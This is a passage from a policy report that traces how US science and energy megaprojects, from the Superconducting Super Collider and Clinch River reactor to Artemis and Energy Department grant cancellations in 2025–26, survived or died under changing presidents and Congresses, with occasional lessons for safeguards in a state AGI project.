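Isaacman's arrival is only part of the explanation. NASA officials said the idea of reorganizing the flights had been circulating inside the agency for some time, and that the executive order and new money from Congress had made it possible. Before he took over, the administration had also proposed cancelling Gateway in its budget the previous year, but Congress then funded the station in a separate law (The Space Review, 2026). For Gateway, the change of president in 2025 may have mattered as much as the change of administrator.

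Congress resisted these changes much less than it had resisted Obama's. The 2010 act had required NASA to develop the larger SLS versions, but between February and April 2026 NASA ordered the contractors to stop work on them without waiting for a new authorization act. On March 4, the Senate Commerce Committee, which had largely written the 2010 requirement, unanimously approved a bill that did not mention the larger versions. An earlier draft had included them, according to *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026). The House's science committee had passed a significantly different bill in February, so the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

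The 2009 rider, a specific ban in a current spending law, held up a president's plan for more than a year. The requirement for larger rockets was sixteen years old, and its main defenders had lost interest. A safety rule that Congress wrote for an AGI project could weaken in the same way, still in force but with nobody in Congress willing to insist on it.

The new plan for Artemis III also shows that a redirection can make a program more careful. It adds a test of Orion and a lander together in space before NASA sends astronauts to land on the Moon. The old plan had no such test, and Wayne Hale, a former Shuttle program manager, said this had always troubled him. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House's science committee, supported more frequent flights but asked how NASA would deal with recurring findings from its safety advisers. A law fixing the order of the Artemis flights to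 protect them from later administrations would also have prevented NASA from adding the test.

### Where Artemis stands

In an update on October 23, 2026, NASA (2026) kept the 2027 and 2028 dates. It now plans a 14-day Artemis III mission in which Orion docks first with a test version of Blue Origin's lander and then with a test version of SpaceX's. NASA had not chosen an upper stage for Artemis IV and was pursuing both the existing stage and a longer version of the Centaur V, which is already in use on another rocket. At the same event, Isaacman defended the overhaul, saying that NASA would no longer create programs "too big to fail, too costly to succeed" (Cowing, 2026).

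Northrop Grumman plans three demonstration missions for the Moon base using technology derived from Gateway's HALO module, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Northrop Grumman repurpose Gateway elements for Moon Base demo missions* (2026). The missions are meant to develop power, communications and other equipment that can survive the two-week lunar night.

Artemis still depends on the yearly budget. The White House proposed cutting NASA's funding by almost 25 percent for fiscal 2026, but Congress passed a $24.4 billion budget that essentially reversed the cut. The administration then asked for nearly the same reduction for fiscal 2027, as Space.com reported in *NASA's Artemis 2 moonshot was just the 'opening act'* (2026). The next presidential term begins in January 2029, so if the Artemis IV landing slips by a year, the next administration will decide whether to fly it.

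## The annual vote in Congress: the Superconducting Super Collider

In 1993 the new president, Bill Clinton, asked Congress for $640 million to continue building the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas. Congress instead closed the project, on which the country had already spent about $2 billion. Constellation, by contrast, ended because a new president wanted to replace it, and Congress used a spending bill to slow him down.

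### What the collider was for, and what it would cost

The collider was to send two beams of protons in opposite directions around an underground ring 87 kilometers long and make them collide. Physicists wanted to learn why elementary particles have mass. The leading theory predicted a particle called the Higgs boson but not its mass, so physicists wanted a machine powerful enough to find it across a wide range of possible masses, or to find whatever else was responsible. The collisions would have reached 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV), more than 20 times the energy of the collider at Fermilab, a government laboratory near Chicago.

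Ronald Reagan approved the project in 1987. Michael Riordan argues in *A bridge too far* (2016) that the collider's planned energy of 40 TeV was mainly a political choice. The Reagan administration wanted to restore American leadership in particle physics, and European physicists were planning a collider of about 14 TeV at CERN, their laboratory near Geneva. A 20 TeV machine would have been cheaper, but it would have made people ask why the United States didn't just join the European one.

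The estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to about $11 billion in six years. The Energy Department first estimated $4.4 billion, and later $5.3 billion including the detectors that would record the collisions, according to *October 1993*, a short history by the American Physical Society. In 1989 a senior official said the department would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all. Late that year it became clear that a less risky design would cost roughly $2 billion more. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, proposed lowering the collider's energy to 35 TeV to save some of that money, but an advisory panel unanimously kept it at 40 TeV. The department's 1991 estimate was $8.25 billion, not counting $1.2 billion that it expected others to pay. By June 1993, GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) put the total above $11 billion.

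Congress caused a little of this increase. For fiscal 1993 the department requested $650 million and received about $515 million. James Watkins, the outgoing energy secretary, estimated in a letter that the shortfall would add $50 million to the final cost if Congress made it up the next year, and as much as $200 million if it waited until fiscal 1996. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) summarized the letter in *Outgoing DOE Secretary Urges Full Funding for SSC* (1993).

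### Five years of votes

The collider was funded through the annual energy and water spending bill, so opponents could try to remove its money every year. The table uses roll calls from Voteview, a database of congressional votes, and reports from the time by the American Physical Society and the American Institute of Physics, including *Back from the Precipice* (1993).

| Date | Chamber | Against the collider | For the collider | Share against |
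|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | House | 93 | 330 | 22% |
| 1991 | House | 165 | 251 | 40% |
| July 1991 | Senate | 37 | 62 | 37% |
| June 1992 | House | 232 | 181 | 56% |
| August 1992 | Senate | 32 | 62 | 34% |
| June 1993 | House | 280 | 150 | 65% |
| September 1993 | Senate | 42 | 57 | 42% |
| October 1993 | House | 282 | 143 | 66% |

In June 1992 the House voted to remove $450 million for the collider and leave $34 million to shut it down, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Super Collider* (1992). The Senate voted to keep the collider and prevailed in the final bill, which George H. W. Bush signed in October, a month before he lost the presidential election.

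The House voted against the collider again on June 24, 1993, on an amendment by Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat. This time its opponents prepared for the Senate to restore the funding. When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, a conference committee with members from both writes the final text. The House members who would normally negotiate this bill all supported the collider. In August, 117 representatives asked the Speaker to appoint some opponents too, and threatened to fight any bill that funded the collider, AIP reported. No opponents got seats on the committee. The Senate voted to keep the collider, and the committee put the full $640 million into the bill.

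On October 19, a supporter of the collider tried to prevent a direct vote on it and lost, 159 to 264. Slattery then moved to send the bill back to the committee with instructions to end the project, and won, 282 to 143. AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) describes these maneuvers. Two days later the committee, with Slattery now present, agreed to end the collider and spend the $640 million on closing it down. By shutting out their critics and insisting on full funding, the collider's supporters may have lost any chance of a compromise.

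Clinton signed the bill on October 28. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1994*, he called the collider's termination "a serious loss for the field of high energy physics". A veto would have blocked money for the rest of the Energy Department without giving the collider any.

### The new members

The 1992 election brought more than 110 new members into the House, many of whom had promised to cut spending. In the key House vote, 81 of the 113 freshmen who voted (72 percent) opposed the collider, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). A Republican freshman said most of them had arrived with a bias against it.

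The House would have voted against the collider in 1993 even without its freshmen. In both votes that year, about 63 or 64 percent of returning members opposed it, compared with 56 percent of the House a year earlier. Some returning members had probably changed their minds, although departures may explain part of the difference. All the returning members had just been through an election in which the federal deficit was a major issue.

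Before the election, the collider already had its funding for the year. Even so, Veggeberg reported in *Renewed SSC Funding Fails To Eliminate Physicists' Concerns* that uncertainty about the next Congress and the next president was making it harder for the laboratory to attract scientists and foreign money.

### What the change of president contributed

Bush had claimed Texas as his home state and personally supported the collider. After the House vote of June 1992, he told the collider's director, "We will fight with you for it", according to a transcript from the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library. Even so, the share of House votes against the project rose from 22 to 56 percent while he was president, and by about ten more points in Clinton's first year.

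Clinton also supported the collider, at least officially. He wrote to the House Appropriations Committee in June 1993, and his vice president, Al Gore, who had voted against the collider as a senator, telephoned Texas Democrats on its behalf. The White House's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1993) said the administration would "strongly oppose" any amendment to end the project. After the June vote, Clinton told reporters "I am for the collider," American Banker reported. Accounts differ on how hard he pressed, and Texas's two Republican senators gave him little reason to try harder. They had been attacking his economic plan and calling for spending cuts, even though their own state stood to gain most from the collider.

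Although the administration defended the collider, Clinton's budget request may have done it more harm than any lack of enthusiasm. The request was larger than the previous year's appropriation, but Watkins had said that keeping to the schedule would take $1.2 billion in fiscal 1994, some of it from abroad. Clinton proposed to build the collider more slowly instead. GAO estimated that the slower schedule would add at least another $1.6 billion to the total cost, and warned that the project might never be finished if yearly funding stayed so low (AIP summarized the report).

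Clinton also passed up a chance to ask for foreign money. In early 1993 his energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter from him asking Japan's prime minister for $1 billion. The National Security Council objected that Japan might conclude the United States cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia, and Clinton never sent the letter. Riordan, who drew on memos that surfaced at Clinton's presidential library in 2014, thinks a Japanese contribution might have kept the project alive. Japan had not made a major commitment under Bush either.

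The change of president therefore probably weakened a project that was already losing support in the House. A study that recorded only the party in power would count the collider as a Republican program that ended under a Democratic president, and its readers might wrongly attribute the cancellation to the president rather than to Congress.

### Why Congress turned against it

Opponents cited the deficit more often than any other argument. Slattery told the House that without a $300 billion deficit, it would not have to worry so much about such projects. Yet $640 million was only about 0.2 percent of that deficit, and closing the collider took up the same sum in the first year. Large deficits tended to protect the agencies in Carpenter and Lewis's data, but they did not protect the collider. The deficit explains why members wanted a visible cut, but it does not explain why they chose the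 collider.

The collider's management made it an easy choice for cancellation. In May 1993, GAO reported that the main contractor still had no working system to control cost and schedule (*Federal Research*). Malcolm Wallop, a senator who supported the collider, thought the questionable spending was small, but said it was about the only part of the program that members of Congress could understand. Future costs were a larger reason for doubt. According to GAO, more than 80 percent of the work remained, and the contractor had identified $2 billion in possible further increases, against a reserve of $843 million.

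*Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history of the collider by Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, traces many of these problems to the project's size. Physicists had never managed anything so large, and they clashed with engineers recruited from the defense industry. They were also building a new laboratory, which the book estimates cost about $2 billion more than building next to Fermilab would have. Many senior physicists did not want to move to Texas.

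CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) also went over budget, from 2.8 billion to more than 4.3 billion Swiss francs. It had an experienced team and an existing tunnel. CERN's member governments dealt with a large overrun in 2001 through its council rather than by a yearly vote in a legislature. The LHC's survival fits Riordan's view that inexperience doomed the American project, but it fits the view that annual votes did just as well.

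The collider also attracted little foreign money. The government wanted other countries to pay a third of the cost, but by January 1993 it had agreements with Russia, China and India for only about $22 million in equipment and work. American officials had offered other countries little say in the design. *Some remarks concerning the Cost/Benefit Analysis applied to LHC at CERN* (2015) describes a meeting in Washington at which European and Japanese representatives asked whether they could still discuss the design. The leader of the American delegation replied, "the president has decided to build SSC, you join or leave it".

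The effect of the end of the Cold War is harder to assess. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) argues that it removed the motive of national prestige, which had helped large scientific projects win political support. That may be true, but the same House kept a space station that had even more to do with prestige and cost more than twice as much.

### The space station in the same week

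On June 23, 1993, the day before it voted against the collider, the House voted 216 to 215 to reject an amendment that would have ended the space station. The amendment covered only the station's authorization, but five days later the House also voted to keep the station's funding, by 220 to 196.

The administration had given members a new station design to vote on. In February, Clinton had ordered NASA to cut the program's cost over five years from $14.4 billion to no more than $9 billion. Even the cheapest design missed that target, but the station was getting smaller while the collider was getting more expensive. The administration also lobbied harder for the station. Gore went to the Capitol on the day of the vote, and NASA's administrator made more than 100 calls in 36 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993).

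The space station also supported more jobs in more places than the collider. David Obey, a critic of the station, complained in 1992 that NASA had put contracts in a majority of congressional districts, the Los Angeles Times reported. More than 4,000 people worked on it in California alone. Still, 18 of California's 52 representatives voted to end it.

Most of the station's advantage over the collider came from Republicans. The station received 112 Republican votes and 104 Democratic ones. The collider received 65 and 85 the next day, according to AIP's *House Roll Call Vote on Cancellation of Superconducting Super Collider* (1993). Some Republicans saw the station as a way to keep the defense industry's engineers employed after the Cold War. Dana Rohrabacher made that argument for the station but voted to end the collider. Tim Roemer, the Democrat who led the effort to end the station, voted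 to keep the collider.

Foreign partners probably mattered more in later votes on the space station. Europe, Japan and Canada had already agreed to take part, but Russia joined only after the station had survived by a single vote. In June 1994 the House voted 278 to 155 to keep it. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) attributes the result to the agreement with Russia, along with the redesign, cost-cutting and hard lobbying.

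A state AGI project could spread jobs as widely as the space station did, through data centers, power plants and chip factories. Its safety testers would probably be a much smaller group in one or two places. A member of Congress who wanted a symbolic cut might find it easier to reduce the testers' funding than the whole project's, even if the president had requested the testers' funding.

### The tunnel, the staff and American particle physics

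Workers had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel when Congress ended the project. Full-time employees could receive up to 90 days of termination pay, and AIP's *It's Over* (1993) predicted that the decision would affect about 15,000 jobs nationwide. The equipment was put up for sale. In 2006 the multimillionaire Johnnie Bryan Hunt bought the site to build a data storage center, but he died six months later. A chemical manufacturer bought the site in 2012.

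The cancellation did not bring more money to other areas of physics. According to *How hadron collider experiments contributed to the development of QCD* (2018), a government advisory panel recommended in 1994 that the United States take a significant part in the Large Hadron Collider, and in 1997 the Energy Department recommended spending more than $531 million on it. Even a decade after the cancellation, a particle physicist complained that graduate students were "staying away in droves", according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009).

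Fermilab's collider closed in 2011. The next year, physicists at CERN announced that they had found the Higgs boson in collisions of 7 to 8 TeV, about a fifth of the energy that American physicists had insisted on to be sure of finding it.

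## Vetoes, vacant boards and expiring money: three energy projects

A president who cannot persuade Congress to end a program can still delay it, and the program may not survive the delay. Jimmy Carter failed to cancel the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, but he held up construction for the rest of his term. By the time Ronald Reagan revived the project, much of the case for it had gone. In 1984, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation lost its power to make new deals because too few directors remained on its board. FutureGen, a coal plant meant to capture its own carbon dioxide, lost more than two years when the administration that had started it withdrew. New money revived the project, but it later ran out of time to spend that money.

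### Clinch River and the case against plutonium

An ordinary nuclear reactor gets most of its energy from uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. But when an atom of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it usually turns within days into plutonium-239, which can sustain one. A breeder reactor is designed to make more fuel this way than it uses. Each plutonium atom that splits releases almost three neutrons on average. One of them must split another atom to keep the reaction going, and more than one of the others, on average, must turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Engineers usually cool breeders with liquid sodium, because water would slow the neutrons and leave too few for breeding.

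In the early 1970s, energy planners expected demand for electricity to grow quickly and uranium to become scarce. The government and the nuclear industry agreed to build a demonstration breeder reactor on the Clinch River in Tennessee. The 1972 estimate was $500 million, split evenly, but Richard Nixon persuaded Congress to cap industry's share at $250 million however much the cost rose, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor II* (1977). The League, an environmental group that opposed the reactor, put the cost at $2.2 billion by 1977, which reduced industry's share from half to about 11 percent.

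Carter's main objection was that breeders could help spread nuclear weapons. A chemical plant has to separate a breeder's plutonium from the used fuel before it can serve as new fuel, and separated plutonium can also be used in a bomb. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In April 1977 Carter announced that the United States would put off commercial reprocessing of used fuel indefinitely and delay commercial breeders, and he hoped other countries would follow. Supporters of Clinch River answered that France and the Soviet Union were building breeders anyway, so the United States would lose its technical lead without stopping anyone from getting plutonium.

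Carter first tried to withhold money by proposing, in May 1977, to defer $31.8 million that Congress had already appropriated. The Comptroller General (1977), who heads GAO, accepted that Carter had used the right form of message but doubted that he had the legal authority to curtail the project as he planned. The Senate then rejected by 11 votes an amendment that would have left only $33 million to shut down the project. The Senate's bill kept the full $150 million despite Carter's veto threat (League of Conservation Voters, *Nuclear Breeder Reactor*, 1977).

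Carter vetoed the final authorization bill on November 5, 1977, his first veto as president. The veto had little effect on the bill's other programs because, as he pointed out in his message, Congress had already appropriated money for most of them (U.S. Senate, 1977). But Clinch River still received $150 million for 1978, almost twice as much as the vetoed bill would have authorized. The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics* explains that Senators Henry Jackson and Howard Baker got around the veto by obtaining a GAO opinion that ending the project was "substantially inconsistent" with its original authorization. On that reading, Congress would have to pass a law to end the project, and leaving it out of one bill was not enough.

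Neither side could win during the rest of Carter's term, and the project kept its staff and went on ordering parts but did not start construction. Carter complained that the government was "compelled to spend $15 million per month" (a rate of $180 million a year) on a reactor he considered premature and outdated, according to the American Presidency Project's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*.

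### The Senate ends the reactor under Reagan

In 1981 the Reagan administration backed $254 million for the Clinch River breeder reactor. The House Science and Technology Committee voted 22 to 18 against the money, and some conservatives called the project a boondoggle, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor*. The Senate narrowly kept the project going. It voted 48 to 46 in 1981 against halving the reactor's money, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1981). In 1982 it voted 49 to 48 to restore money that the House had removed, according to the League's scorecard for that year.

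Clinch River was by then the largest public-works project in the country, according to *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019). That made it an obvious target for anyone who wanted to cut spending, and conservatives joined environmental groups against it. An article from the time, *Perils of Clinch River*, repeats a rumor that some conservatives wanted to punish Baker, by then the Senate's Republican leader, for helping to pass a tax increase in 1982. The article also gives a simpler reason, which is that the recession had cut demand for energy and uranium was abundant and getting cheaper, so a reactor designed to save uranium was less useful.

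In 1983 the project's supporters tried to answer the complaint about cost. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $2.5 billion for construction, with private investors putting up $1 billion. But the government would have guaranteed the investors' money, so taxpayers would still have carried most of the risk. On October 26 the Senate rejected the plan, 56 to 40. The League of Conservation Voters' *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* says industry had by then cut its pledge to 3 percent of the cost. But a fixed pledge of $250 million would be 3 percent of a little over $8 billion, so industry's share could have fallen only because the total cost grew.

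The Energy Department still needed legal grounds to end the project. That December, the Comptroller General's *Propriety of Energy Department's terminating the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1983) found them in the project's contracts, which allowed termination if there was too little money to carry on effectively. Congress had approved none for fiscal 1984. The opinion distinguished this from the disputes of 1977 and 1978, when Congress had been providing money that the president did not want to use.

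The reactor survived Carter's four years of opposition but was cancelled less than three years into the term of a successor who supported it. Carter's delay probably contributed, because a half-built reactor would have been harder to abandon in 1983, when members of Congress could have argued that finishing it was cheaper than starting again. But the cost estimate had already more than quadrupled before Carter could do much to the project, and he had no influence over uranium prices after he left office. His resistance kept the reactor at an early stage while the argument for it got weaker. Anyone who thinks the reactor was a mistake can reasonably count that as a benefit.

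### The Synthetic Fuels Corporation and its board

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980, a year after the Iranian revolution drove up oil prices. The Energy Security Act set a target of producing synthetic fuels equal to 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Companies would make the fuels from coal, oil shale and tar sands, and Congress appropriated $19 billion in 1980 to help them.

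The corporation mainly offered companies loan guarantees and price guarantees. Under a price guarantee, the government pays the difference when a plant's product sells for less than an agreed price. Take a hypothetical guarantee of $60 a barrel for a plant that makes 50,000 barrels a day. The government pays about $180 million a year if oil sells for $50, and about $640 million if it sells for $25. Actual guarantees were capped, so a large enough fall in the oil price could use up the support and leave the company with the losses.

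A chairman and six other directors ran the corporation. The president nominated them and the Senate had to confirm them, according to a GAO legal opinion on the first board. The Senate adjourned in October 1980 without voting on Carter's nominees, so he gave five of them temporary appointments that did not need its consent. In his *Statement on the Recess Appointments of Five Members*, Carter said the war in the Persian Gulf showed why the country could not wait. He lost the election a month later, which meant a new president could choose the directors soon after the corporation opened.

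Reagan's directors made few deals. By the spring of 1984 the corporation had completed its first award, $120 million in support for the Cool Water coal gasification plant in California, but the corporation itself was in serious trouble. Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement* describes the case of Victor Thompson, who had just become the corporation's president. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused a bank holding company he had recently headed of understating its losses. Thompson had not told the other directors about the investigation. While on the board, he had also tried to sell stock in the bank to an oilman seeking subsidies from the corporation for two projects.

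Thompson resigned, and the board no longer had the quorum it needed to make decisions. It had been planning to commit about $10 billion soon, according to a May 1984 press report, *Mr Reagan wants to slash synfuels budget*. On May 14 Reagan asked Congress to cancel $9.5 billion of the corporation's money and to limit the rest to projects whose fuel would not cost much more than the expected market price. This test would probably eliminate nine of the ten projects under consideration, according to the same report. Reagan also announced three nominations to the board, with a fourth to follow (Reagan Library, 1984), which suggests that only three of the seven seats were filled.

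Congress took several months to settle on a cut. The League of Conservation Voters' *Cutting Synthetic Fossil Fuel Subsidies I* records that the House refused in July, by 148 to 261, to protect the corporation's money from amendments. In August, the League reports, the House voted 236 to 177 to limit the cut to $5 billion instead of $10 billion. Congress eventually took back $7.2 billion. Reagan was still filling board seats on October 10, when he nominated Thomas Corcoran, an Illinois congressman, according to the Reagan Library's *Nomination of Thomas Corcoran* (1984).

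In April 1985 the Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* said that many people now saw the corporation as an agency without a mission. The Los Angeles Times' *President OKs Emergency Funds to Run Agencies* reported that in December its supporters in the Senate held up a stopgap spending bill so that it could approve another $684 million in loan guarantees before Congress abolished it. Congress abolished the corporation that same month, and it closed in April 1986 (Bradley 2018, *The U.S. Synthetic Fuels Corporation*).

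### Oil prices or politics?

Oil prices probably explain why the corporation never came close to its production goals. Its plants were economical only if oil stayed expensive, and prices had been falling since 1981. Companies dropped most of the big projects while the corporation still had plenty of money to offer, sometimes after spending millions of dollars of their own. The smaller companies that applied lacked the capacity to build large plants, according to EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation*.

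The Great Plains plant in North Dakota is a rough test, because its support came from the Energy Department and did not depend on the corporation's board. The department guaranteed a $1.5 billion loan, and the plant began making gas from coal commercially in late 1984. Its private owners still abandoned it when the government refused more aid, and in 1985 the department took over a plant that could not compete. This account comes from *The Death of Synfuels* in *Resources*. Politics was involved in the refusal, but the plant's need for a second rescue within about a year of opening weakens the case for building more like it.

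Politics better explains when and how the corporation ended. Reagan had chosen its directors, and the lack of a quorum stopped new commitments while Congress debated the cut. In 1984 the League of Conservation Voters, a critic of synthetic fuels, thought $3.3 billion would be more than enough to test every technology proposed for support. Even with cheaper oil, Congress could have cut the corporation to a research program of that size, as insurance against another rise in prices. It chose instead to abolish the corporation, just before the worst of the oil-price collapse in 1986.

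The vacancies may have saved money, because a full board could have committed billions of dollars in 1984 to plants that would have opened after oil prices collapsed.

The effect of board vacancies depends on whether a project needs the board's vote to proceed or to stop. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation needed a board vote to spend money, so vacancies stopped the spending. If a state AGI project needed its safety board's approval before each large training run, a president who left seats empty would stop the training. But if training could go ahead unless the board voted to halt it, the same vacancies would let the project continue without that check. A law that gave the board power over the project would therefore need to specify what happens when the board cannot vote.

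### FutureGen and the wrong kind of dollars

In 2003, George W. Bush's administration started FutureGen, a project to build a plant that would turn coal into gas, burn the gas to make electricity, and capture about 90 percent of the carbon dioxide and store it underground. According to GAO, the Energy Department was to pay 74 percent of the cost and a group of companies the rest.

In January 2008 the same administration withdrew from the plan. Samuel Bodman, the energy secretary, said the cost had nearly doubled, from $950 million to $1.8 billion. The department proposed to support carbon capture at several commercial plants instead of building one of its own. It had already put $174 million into FutureGen, according to Electricity Forum's *Energy Department erred on coal project*.

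Bodman's comparison was wrong. GAO found that the $950 million was in constant 2004 dollars, which leave out future inflation, while the $1.8 billion included inflation through 2017. At 3 percent a year, inflation alone would raise a $1,000 cost in 2004 to about $1,470 in 2017. Chemistry World's *A mathematical mix up at the US Department of Energy* reported that, on a comparable basis, the estimate had risen 39 percent, to about $1.3 billion.

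A 39 percent increase before construction is still a reason to worry. But the department's fossil energy office had analyzed 13 ways to save money within the original program, such as capturing less carbon dioxide, according to GAO's *Clean Coal* (2009). Bodman could have chosen one of those, or waited a few months for the companies' new estimate, which Physics World reported was due in June 2008. A House report later called his mistake an "inexcusable error for the head of a federal agency". The replacement program drew only a few applications in October 2008, according to *Clean Coal*.

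It is unclear whether the original FutureGen plant would have worked. A later plant in Kemper County, Mississippi, also tried to gasify coal and capture the carbon dioxide. Its cost passed $7 billion, and in 2017 its owner gave up on coal and ran it on natural gas. The error kept the government from weighing its options fairly. The administration that launched FutureGen made that error, so a rule that protected programs only from new presidents would not have prevented it.

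The Obama administration revived FutureGen with $1 billion from the 2009 economic stimulus law. In 2010 the department redesigned it as FutureGen 2.0, which would refit an old power plant in Illinois to burn coal in oxygen instead of air. The exhaust would then be mostly carbon dioxide and water vapor, making the carbon dioxide easier to capture. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that criticizes federal spending, noted that the new plant would capture about 80 percent of its carbon dioxide, down from 90 percent in the original design. It also pointed out that the design went far beyond existing experience, since the plant would generate up to 200 megawatts and the next largest plant of its kind being planned would generate only 10 megawatts.

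The department had to commit the stimulus money by September 30, 2010, and spend it by September 30, 2015, when any balance would go back to the Treasury. The plant, its pipeline and its storage wells needed permits, private financing and a buyer for the electricity, and lawsuits slowed the project down. In February 2015 the department decided that the project could not use the money in time and began to close it down. Obama was still president and had not turned against carbon capture. FutureGen had started too late under the stimulus law to finish a first-of-its-kind plant before the money expired.

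The deadline made some sense in 2009 because Congress wanted to create jobs during a recession, but it suited a demonstration plant much less well. If a safety problem forced a long pause in an AGI project whose money also expired on a fixed date, its managers might have to choose between restarting early and losing the money, unless Congress kept the money available after the pause.

### The Energy Department's cancellations since 2025

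Congress avoided that problem in the infrastructure law of 2021 by providing about $21.5 billion for clean energy demonstrations as no-year money, which does not expire. The Energy Department created an Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations that December to manage the projects, with companies generally paying at least half the cost. By November 2025 the office had committed more than $18 billion to about 100 projects, according to GAO's *Plan Needed to Meet Statutory Requirements for Clean Energy Demonstration Projects* (2026).

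The money could remain available after a president left office, but on his first day back, Donald Trump ordered agencies to pause and review certain payments under the 2021 law and the 2022 climate law. During 2025 the demonstration office lost more than 80 percent of its staff, including everyone it had hired to check the costs of large projects independently, according to NOTUS's *The Energy Department Is Failing to Meet Oversight Requirements, Congress’ Watchdog Says*.

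In May 2025 the Department of Energy announced that it was cancelling 24 demonstration awards worth more than $3.7 billion, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *The High Cost of Retreat*. A larger round followed that October, at the start of a government shutdown. The department's *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion* (2025) said that 321 awards had failed an individual financial review. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had just listed 16 states that would lose money, all of which had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024.

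The cuts affected hydrogen hubs, regional groups of plants that would make and use hydrogen. California's hub lost up to $1.2 billion and the Pacific Northwest's up to $1 billion, while hubs in Texas and in West Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania kept their funding, according to *Court Says WH Illegally Blocked Billions in Clean Energy Grants* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Newsmax.

Counts of the cancellations differ because they cover different awards:

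| What the count covers | Awards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration awards, announced in May 2025 | 24 | more than $3.7 billion |
| Awards announced in October 2025 | 321 | $7.56 billion |
| All announced terminations since January 2025, counted in April 2026 by former department staff | 356 | $12.5 billion |
| Awards terminated in the department's review under the 2021 and 2022 laws | 155 | about $9.1 billion |

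The former staff's count comes from Grist's *Trump is blocking billions of dollars of grants*. The last row comes from PJ Media's *USDA Says It Reviewed Biden's Billions, but GAO Couldn't Tell What Survived* (2026), which summarizes a GAO audit, *Funding Status*. The department told GAO that another 381 awards, worth $19.6 billion, would continue. *GAO Says Energy Dept. Cut $9.1B In Projects Under Trump* (Briseño, 2026) reports that the demonstration office took the deepest cut.

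An announced termination still has to be carried out. The department had marked 35 of the demonstration office's projects for termination, worth $6.4 billion, but by November 2025 it had not released any of that money for other uses. Utility Dive reported that eight projects had begun to close out and that some companies were appealing. In April 2026 the department circulated a list of awards it would keep or modify. The Clean Air Task Force's *Continued uncertainty* (2026) found that this list included 268 of the 308 awards on a reported October 2025 list of further targets, but only 16 of the 340 on that month's list of announced cancellations.

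An award could also stall without appearing on any list. The former staff found many cases in which the department had stopped settling disputes or answering requests to continue to the next stage. If a company has to pay half the cost of a plant, a year of silence may be enough to end the project, because its lenders and suppliers have deadlines even if the federal money does not. Pennsylvania's hydrogen projects had bipartisan support and were not among those cut in October 2025, yet they were still stalled a year later, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Pennsylvania hydrogen hubs stall under Trump*.

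### What the courts have changed

The city of St. Paul, Minnesota, and several clean energy groups sued over the October cancellations. On January 12, 2026, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the department had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. He wrote that political considerations do not automatically make an agency's decision unlawful, but that the choice must be rationally connected to its stated purpose. E&E News' *Judge rejects Trump DOE grant cancellations in blue states* reported that the department had spared nearly identical projects in states that voted for Trump.

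The ruling restored only the seven awards in the lawsuit, worth nearly $28 million, according to Latitude Media's *A DC judge just gave canceled DOE awards a path forward*. In June, Mehta vacated the cancellation of 11 more awards, worth $82.1 million, Utility Dive reported. The two rulings together covered about 1.5 percent of the money in the October announcement.

The clearest account of how the department chose its targets came out in July 2026, in a separate case brought by University of California researchers. Jeffrey Novak, a senior department lawyer, conceded that the department had included grants "based solely on the political identity of the grant recipient's state". Officials had marked 624 grants for termination or cancellation. The White House budget office picked 284 of them, all but one linked to a state that had voted for Harris and had two senators in the Democratic caucus.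 The other 340, linked to states that had voted for Trump or had a Republican senator, kept their funding. *Trump admin canceled energy research grants tied to blue states*, an Attack of the Fanboy article relaying the New York Times, gives these numbers.

Energy secretary Chris Wright had called the cuts "business decisions" (Daly 2026, *Trump administration admits it canceled $7.6 billion in clean energy projects*), and his department still denies that politics influenced them. But the administration concedes in the filing why the department cancelled these awards and not others (McDonald 2026, *Wright's Hairsplitting Statements About Canceled Energy Grants in Blue States*). Reviewers may have marked all 624 projects because they thought them weak, but that cannot explain why 340 of them survived. Novak also wrote that the October decision was not based on "any programmatic, statutory,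 cost-reduction, or performance-based factor" (The Spokesman-Review, *Energy Department says grants were cut because states voted blue*). This is unusually direct evidence that a project can lose its money for reasons other than its merits.

Winning in court has not quickly restored the work. Connecticut Public's *Blumenthal, Lamont* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 Connecticut officials complained that the department had still not released the state's grants, including some that the June ruling covered. *Energy Dept. Sued Again Over 'Blue State' Grant Terminations* (Muyskens, 2026) reports that another group of recipients had sued earlier that month.

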